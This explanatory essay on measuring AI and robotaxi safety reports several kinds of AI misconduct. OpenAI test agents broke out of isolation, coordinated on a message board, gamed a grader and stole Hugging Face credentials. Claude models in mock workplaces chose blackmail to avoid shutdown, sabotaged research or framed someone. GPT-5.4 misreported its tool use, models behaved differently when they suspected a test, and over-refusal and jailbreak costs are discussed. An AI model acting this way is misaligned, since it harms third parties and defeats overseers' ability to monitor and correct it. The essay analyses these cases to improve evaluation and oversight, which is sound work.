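Evaluators now report something close to Littlewood's measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its own experts take to find a jailbreak. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For two models released six months apart, however, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports much weaker protection against other harmful content, with a time of 10 minutes compared with 5 hours for biological misuse. The institute also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to break. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the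 institute attributes most of the rest to how much work the developer put into safeguards.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures a model's security by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It estimated that an attacker with the toolkit would spend $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, replied in WIRED that the results are not a comprehensive assessment, because jailbreaks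 differ in severity.

These prices depend heavily on who is attacking. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who puts in little effort, and notes that for some models an expert could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks. For example, the security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that UK AISI reported, which may be why FAR.AI's toolkit later failed, but UK AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. A price of $14,000 is also reassuring only if a jailbreak is worth less than that to the attacker, so it would stop most curious teenagers but not a criminal group that expects to make a million dollars.

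OpenAI reports a more traditional measure for the successor, GPT-6 Astra. It reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on a fixed set of requests, and attackers will try others.

Claude Fable 5 shows that a good test result can come into doubt within days of a model's release. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and Anthropic reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak. The model launched on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the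 bypass gave attackers nothing new because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still suspended the model for everyone, trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access on 1 July. It also conceded that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

People disagree about what counts as a breach. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only public information. The threshold for success matters even in a controlled test. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on that year's filters, require an answer to cover a minimum number of topics, and a lower minimum would have let more attacks count as successful.

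Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. Two of its four criteria measure the attacker's effort, both in finding the method and in turning it into an attack. The other two measure what the attacker gains, based on how far the method goes beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. The gain depends on what else is available. A jailbreak that revealed a serious software flaw in 2021, before anyone else could find it, would score high, but one that reveals the same flaw today would score zero. Comparing a model with a novice who has a search engine involves the same choice of baseline.

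### Most users are not attackers

A developer could reasonably reply that the great majority of users are not trying to break a chatbot, and that most of the harm it does may be accidental. Littlewood and colleagues would have partly agreed. They set accidental breaches aside because ordinary reliability methods already handle them. A model can give dangerously wrong medical advice when no one is attacking it. Measuring the effort needed to breach a model would not reveal this problem, and a developer who worked only on jailbreaks could miss it.

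Ordinary traffic is also the right place to measure how much safeguards obstruct harmless use. At ten million conversations a day, refusing an extra 0.38% would turn away 38,000 more people daily, nearly all of them with harmless requests. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June flagged more routine coding and debugging work. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Whether that was wise depends on how many biologists the old filter obstructed and how much less effort an attacker now needs.

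Ordinary users are harder to separate from users who look for failures when the model is an agent. Someone who asks an agent to summarise the day's email has no hostile intent, but one of the emails may contain text that a stranger wrote to mislead the agent. Any resulting failure would appear in ordinary traffic, at a rate that depends on how many strangers attempt this.

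## The San Francisco power cut: failures that happen together or only once

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 customers according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and stayed there. Even without an attack, hundreds of the cars had met the same unusual situation on the same afternoon, whereas RAND's formulas assume that what happens in one mile is independent of what happens in the next.

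### Hundreds of cars asking for help

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

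Waymo (2026) reported the details to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides in the state. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, of which there were fewer than 64, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo adds that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

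*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city's agencies admit that they can't cleanly separate the delays the cars caused from those the power cut caused.

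A system that copes every day can fail this quickly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, making 80 requests an hour, and the remote staff can answer 200 an hour. If a blackout makes every car ask once an hour, 800 requests arrive each hour and the queue initially grows by ten cars a minute. The waiting cars block the streets even though each one is behaving cautiously.

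Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its service, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and can now mark a blackout area so that cars there request confirmation less often. Koopman told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this, since the first lights failed almost six hours before Waymo suspended the service. Waymo later apologised at a city hearing and agreed that cities rely too heavily on emergency crews to move stalled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

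Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a fault or meet the same event. In San Francisco the cars met the same event and also depended on the same remote staff. Gioino (2026) reported that more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, trapping some passengers for up to two hours. The local police blamed a "system failure" (The Express Tribune, 2026), which suggests that the cars shared a fault.

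Fixing one shared cause of failure does not remove the others. On 4 July 2026, stalled Waymo cars added to San Francisco's holiday gridlock, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in the city again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. The danger would be greater in a larger emergency, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen cars after an earthquake.

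### What clustering does to a sample

The incidents with driverless cars during the San Francisco power cut were not independent, so their probability can't be calculated as if they were. With an average of six incidents per Saturday, that calculation would put the chance of 42 or more on one Saturday at about 1 in 10²¹.

Clustering also makes a large count less informative. If the 1,593 long stops had been independent, they would determine the underlying rate to within about 5%. But if one power cut caused them all, they are a sample of one for predicting next year's stops, and a count of one is compatible with a true average of anything from 0.025 to 5.6 power cuts a year.

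A clean record can mislead in the same way. Suppose a software fault has a 1 in 10 chance each year of making 1,000 robotaxis crash on the same day. That averages 100 crashes a year, but nine years out of ten would have none. If the crashes were independent and still averaged 100 a year, a year without any would be practically impossible.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers holds up fairly well against this objection, because its injury crashes have mostly happened one at a time, on different days and streets. The comparison supports a claim about crashes of that kind but provides much less evidence about the risk of a bad update that reaches the whole fleet overnight.

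Survey statisticians correct for clustering with a formula. Suppose n trials come in groups of m, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within a group are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent trials that would be equally informative, is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The three million tasks that the AI agent needed to complete without wrongly deleting a file could consist of 1,000 near-copies of each of 3,000 situations.

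| Similarity within a group (ρ) | Effective number of tasks | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 273,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 29,700 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two middle bounds are rough, because the formula was made for measuring a rate, not for records with no failures. Still, even a slight similarity between copies removes most of the effective sample. With ρ at 0.1, running each situation 10,000 times instead of 1,000 raises the effective number only from 29,700 to about 30,000, while doubling the number of situations doubles it.

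In the extreme case, where a million copies of one model face a single situation, the formula gives an effective sample of about 1/ρ, which is 100 trials if ρ is 0.01 and two if ρ is 0.5. Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many others. They don't always act alike, because developers usually let a model choose its words partly at random and each copy may have seen different text beforehand. But a developer who reports a million successful runs should also report how many different situations those runs covered.

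### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It intended the agents in these tests to work separately and without internet access. But some found ways to communicate, left their test environment, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

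Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how an automatic grader would score their work.

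The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected. Booth (2026) notes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more harm. The incident remains the most severe of its kind on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company keeps updating.

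A test with 700 agents provides less evidence than 700 independent tests would. During one period, Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. If each had decided independently, that share would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But the agents read the same messages and influenced one another. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. If the test were rerun, nearly all the agents might join, or none might if no agent started the board.

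Some agents, however, read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. The failures also became connected differently than in the blackout, where an outside event hit Waymo's cars all at once. Here, OpenAI had set up separate trials and the agents connected them.

OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, paused some training and strengthened the barriers around its tests. It now requires automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the estimate probably benefits from hindsight because OpenAI studied this incident while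 improving its monitors.

### When one failure is too many

The rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. That bound may be enough when a failure means a dropped tray or a deleted file. It is much less reassuring when a single failure would be intolerable and people will use the system far more than they have so far.

Suppose there will be N further uses. A rate of 3/n would cause 3N/n failures on average, so the chance of at least one could be as high as

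1 − e^(−3N/n)

If future use equals past use, the upper limit on this chance is 95%. If future use is a tenth of past use, the limit is 26%. To bring it down to 1%, the system would need a failure-free record about 300 times as long as its planned future use. The true chance may be zero. But Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that an observer with no prior knowledge would give only even odds of a second failure-free period as long as the first.

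AI use has been growing, which worsens the ratio of past to future use. If use doubles every year, each new year brings as much use as all previous years combined, however long the record gets. For a harm that must not happen even once, a developer therefore needs arguments that don't rest on frequencies, such as those in a safety case.

A larger record also doesn't help if it comes from the wrong conditions. For example, a cashier may have handled €50 a day honestly for ten years before getting access to €1 million. An honest person would have this record, but so would a thief waiting for a sum worth stealing. If 1% of cashiers are such thieves, the chance that this one is a thief is still 1% after ten clean years, because both types were certain to produce the same record.

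A model's behaviour can change with its circumstances even if it is not waiting for a particular cue. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. With ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. Three million tasks without such an attempt under those conditions could support a claim that the rate was below one in a million, but the same model could still have a rate of 1 in 10,000 in the test environment. The agents behind the incident had also used an unusually large amount of computation on their tasks, so short trials would probably have missed much of the behaviour.

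### Whether there would be a second attempt

Aviation and road safety improved largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that this approach can't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because that serves its goals, and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction.

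Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, concluded in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work the first time on one that could. Evidence from the weak systems is least reliable when researchers move to the dangerous one, and a mistake at that point can't be corrected.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so serious flaws would show up early. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power to affect the world. An AI would have to get through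 many steps to do enormous harm, and people can block those steps with access limits, monitoring and ordinary security, even if the model is unsafe.

An attack that needs many steps can still be likely to succeed if the agent can keep retrying each one. Suppose an attack needs ten steps and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success. With one attempt per step, the attack succeeds about once in 1,000 times. With ten attempts per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but enough worked for the attack to succeed.

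Monitoring lowers the agent's chance of success. If the agent may retry without limit, but one failed attempt in five leads someone to shut it down, the chance of completing all ten steps is 16%. If half of failed attempts lead to a shutdown, the chance is less than 2%. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is good where failed attempts are easy to notice and somebody responds quickly. It is weak where nobody is watching, and OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on the tests in question. The argument also requires the safeguards to fail independently, because a single flaw that disables several of them turns several steps into one.

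Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. An OpenAI employee was gloomier, telling Booth that models had escaped from test environments before and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might try. Both may be right, because an organisation can neglect precautions that would have worked this time and also lack ones that will work against a stronger model.

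The incident supports the claim that small failures give warning. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what those signs meant, and the tests resumed. San Francisco also had a warning in June 2025, six months before the power cut, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

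Warnings are useful only if people act on them, and there is reason to doubt that they reliably will. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises from 2025 in which participants responded to a loss of control at an AI company. In these exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Outsiders may not even hear of the warnings. Booth notes that the laws in California and New York require companies to disclose a critical incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. This threshold excludes most of the small failures from which others could learn.

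Neither side can point to a decisive case, because people can only learn from failures they survive. Yudkowsky's position would still gain support if serious incidents occurred without smaller ones of the same kind before them, or if models that had behaved well with little access behaved much worse as soon as they had more. It would also gain support if developers kept seeing early signs and continuing anyway, since warnings don't help if developers ignore them.

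Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be stronger if severity rose gradually, if separate safeguards kept stopping attacks that got past the first one, and if each kind of incident became rarer per task once developers had addressed it. Developers could test part of the disagreement by measuring how a model behaves at several levels of access, predicting its behaviour at the next level, and checking the prediction under close supervision. A run of accurate predictions would make low-stakes evidence more valuable. A sceptic could still object that nobody can safely test the last level, where a failure would be irreversible.

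## Waymo's reconstructed fatal crashes: how much simulation should count

Simulators can test failures that are too dangerous to risk on a public road. In March 2021 Waymo published such a test in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). Waymo's cars had driven too few miles for anyone to compare death rates, so its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from the area where the cars operated and replaced the drivers, one at a time, with Waymo's software.

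### Replacing 91 drivers

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had changed. Waymo's software drives cars, so it could not replace motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or lorry drivers, but the sample still included their crashes with cars. The researchers also excluded roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, which Waymo's driverless service did not use at the time. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

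An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs and witness statements to work out how each vehicle had moved. The firm did not know that the work was for Waymo or what the simulations were for.

Scanlon and colleagues divided the drivers into 52 initiators, who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and 39 responders, who had to react. When they replaced a driver with Waymo's software in simulation, they adjusted its starting point so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, the software could have avoided a crash by luck, because it keeps to the speed limit and might reach the junction a few seconds later than a speeding driver. The other driver in the simulation never braked or swerved, although real drivers often do. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

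| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) excluded these and reported that the software avoided or mitigated 100% of the rest. That figure is accurate, but it includes four crashes that still happened, all involving another driver who turned left across the car's path. In one of them, the estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37%.

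The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because people caused these crashes by running red lights, drifting out of their lane or misjudging a gap. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid most of them. A sample of human mistakes also contains none of the mistakes only a machine would make, such as getting the position of an articulated bus's rear wrong. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and say Waymo uses other methods to look for such failures.

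The responder results are more informative, because other people will go on making mistakes around robotaxis. The software avoided 32 of the 39 crashes, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for the share avoided runs from roughly 67% to 91%. In 20 of the 32, it did not need to brake hard or swerve, perhaps because it slowed down earlier than a distracted person would have. The reconstructions may instead have made the task too easy, since they mostly left out other traffic, which could have hidden the turning car.

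Like the average driver in Waymo's crash comparison, the original drivers are a low bar. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2026) uses the same Chandler crashes to compare the software with a simulated human who is always attentive. In the 16 responder cases that required an emergency reaction, Waymo's software avoided 12 crashes and the attentive human avoided 10. The software removed 93% of the serious injury risk and the human removed 84%, so less than half as much risk remained with the software. The comparison covers only the emergency reaction, because both simulations use the software's driving up to that point.

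Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because Waymo can cite its record on real roads for injury crashes instead. It still needs simulation for events that its cars have rarely or never encountered, and by 2026 it was also using driving scenes generated by AI. An engineer can check a reconstructed crash against photographs of the wreck, but generated scenes are harder to check because there is no real event to compare them with.

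### How a simulator earns credit

Simulation credit is the weight that simulated results may carry in a safety argument. Before claiming it, engineers show that the simulator matches reality in cases where they know the real outcome. They can brake a real car on a track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one, or replay a recorded drive and check whether the simulated sensors detect what the real ones did. They also need to compare simulated drivers and pedestrians with recordings of real ones. Then they state the conditions under which the match holds, such as dry roads below 45 miles per hour, and count only results from those conditions. Every Chandler crash with a recorded road surface happened on a dry road, so the study's results can't count as evidence of safety in rain.

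Scanlon and colleagues validated their simulated sensors against recorded data, but the simulation reproduced only the sensors' average performance. An average can hide a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, when another car turns into its path 36 metres ahead. If its brakes slow it by 7.8 metres per second every second, the distance it needs to stop is

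v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 7.8) ≈ 25.6 metres

If the car takes half a second to react, it covers 10 metres before braking and stops 40 centimetres short of the other car. If it takes a full second, it covers 20 metres before braking and hits the other car at about 27 miles per hour. A simulator that always used an average reaction time of half a second would record no crash. The software avoided some of the Chandler crashes by similarly small margins.

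Mismatches of this kind limit what even a huge number of simulations can prove. Let F be the share of simulated cases that end in a crash, and D the share in which the simulator shows a safe outcome but a real car would crash. The real crash rate in such cases is then at most

F + D

If engineers stage 300 situations on a track and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, D could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. A million simulations without a crash would put F below three in a million, but the real crash rate could still be about 1%. Only more comparisons between the simulator and reality would lower that limit.

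Regulators have started to ask for such comparisons. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles include a credibility assessment of simulations, which covers what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits the purpose. National authorities or their technical services carry out the assessment, and a 2026 amendment keeps that arrangement.

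The UN rules that the vehicle forum approved in June 2026 also require credible simulation tools. While experts were finishing the text, the European Commission proposed explaining that an assessor's virtual tests should stay within the tool's scope and capability, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a list of the working documents. The same list includes a June proposal that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation tool and identify its limitations.

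UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and under its treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) the regulation will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months to block it. That points to late January 2027, in line with the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), though UN News expected the regulation to take effect about a month after the vote. How much a simulation should count is also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open the levels of credibility and the safety margins that should cover a simulation's uncertainty.

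### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers of general-purpose AI use simulations too. A benchmark question stands in for a user's question, and a mock workplace with invented colleagues, emails and files stands in for an office where an agent might work. Like a car company, the developer has to show that the results carry over to real use. But a model may also recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

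In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.2 could recognize tests. They gave records of the model's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how somebody might check or grade it.

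| Source of the task | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversations replayed with a new answer | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

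The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every scheming test when asked, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of them. In the others, it may not have noticed the test, or it may have noticed without writing it down. A tester who discards only the runs where the reasoning mentions one could therefore keep many where recognizing the test changed the result.

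Such runs bias the measured failure rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4% of cases when it believes the work is real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, its failure rate in testing will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.49%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real cases, its failure rate in use will be about 3.8%, nearly eight times as high. Running more of the same tests would only make the 0.49% estimate more precise.

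### Replaying real conversations

One way around this problem is to reuse real conversations instead of writing tests, much as Waymo reruns recorded drives with new software. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. Automatic graders then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

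OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the forecasts before looking at the rates in real use, although it had updated the method after the model came out. Across releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

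OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The usual tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of those cases, and replaying conversations did so in 12.

It takes much less work to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying was closer to the truth than this simple forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no more accurate on average. Replaying did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI reasonably stresses these categories because large changes matter most for a release, but nobody knows before a release which categories they will be.

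The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This check is like comparing a simulated car's braking with the real car's.

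Replaying old conversations can't find very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The old conversations may also differ from the ones people will have with a more capable model.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, websites and other programs that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real session and an imitation and asked which was real. At first, the judge mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected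 from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. This is encouraging, although a stronger judge might still see a difference.

Outsiders can't normally replay private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An independent assessor could use WildChat for a rough check, but not to verify a small improvement.

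### When training includes the test

A test can also lose its value when developers train the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes mock workplaces in which Anthropic gave Claude a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, Claude could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

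The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which it behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training data. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Anyone looking only at the first test would have missed this and concluded that the problem was almost solved.

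Training worked better on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These examples lowered the rate in the mock workplaces as much as the large set of similar scenarios had, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and also improved the results of a broader audit. Because the advice examples did not resemble the mock workplaces, the lower rate was better evidence that Claude's behaviour had changed more generally.

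Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Scanlon and colleagues had a similar worry that engineers who judged their software only by the few Chandler crashes might fit its design to them.

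### A credibility assessment for AI tests

A developer that wants results from an AI test environment to count as evidence could start by running a released model in it and comparing the failure rates with those in real use. The comparison should cover each important kind of failure, since a close match on average could hide an error like the one for calculator hacking. For an agent, the developer would also have to show that the simulated tools respond and fail as the real ones do.

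The developer should then state which tasks, tools and users the environment represents, how long the tasks last, and the lowest failure rate it can measure. A test of one-hour tasks would not count as evidence about an agent that works for a week. Some tests should stay hidden from the people who train the model, and an outside assessor should choose at least a few of the cases.

Developers of driverless cars need to meet most of these requirements too. They have less reason to worry that the software will behave well because it recognises a test. A driving network might react to a flaw in the simulator, such as unnaturally clean sensor data, but this could make it drive worse as easily as better. Its training doesn't normally teach it to drive more carefully when it detects signs of a test. Engineers would have to write code to make a car cheat, as Volkswagen's did for diesel emissions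 tests.

A language model could learn to behave well when someone seems to be grading it, even if nobody intended this. Its training text includes descriptions of safety tests, and later training rewards answers that graders approve of. Test results would then make the model look safer than it is.

A developer could look for this by preparing two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from real work, and comparing the failure rates. If the model fails more often in the realistic version, the obvious test understates the risk. Equal rates would be weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised both as tests.

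## AI agents in finance: defining the conditions of permitted use

Test results apply only to the conditions the tests represent, so a developer also has to define the conditions in which people may use the system. For a driverless car, these conditions are called the operational design domain. Banks now use AI agents for tasks such as drafting credit assessments, and some researchers want each agent to have a written domain too.

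### How a car's domain works

Some limits come from what the car can perceive and others from how it can move. For example, cameras work poorly when bright sunlight hits them at an angle, and wet or icy roads lengthen the stopping distance (Hawkins, *Defining the operating environment*). The developer therefore states the lighting, road surfaces, area, road types, times of day and traffic the car can handle. The developer must then show that the car drives safely within these limits, detects when conditions fall outside them, and reaches a safe state when they do.

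Suppose a robotaxi is approved to drive in rain of up to 5 millimetres an hour and needs four minutes to find a safe place to stop. If the rainfall rate is rising by 0.5 millimetres an hour each minute, the car has to start looking when the rate reaches 3 millimetres an hour. If it waited until the rate reached 5, it would spend four minutes driving in conditions it wasn't approved for. A car with a driver on board could hand over control instead of stopping.

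Limits on driving conditions make the evidence usable because the tests, the human baseline and the permitted driving can all refer to the same conditions. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, all on dry roads. If its rate in snow is 20 per million and a tenth of next year's miles are in snow, the overall rate will be 2.45, nearly five times the recorded one. If the permitted conditions exclude snow, the recorded rate remains relevant as long as the cars don't drive in it.

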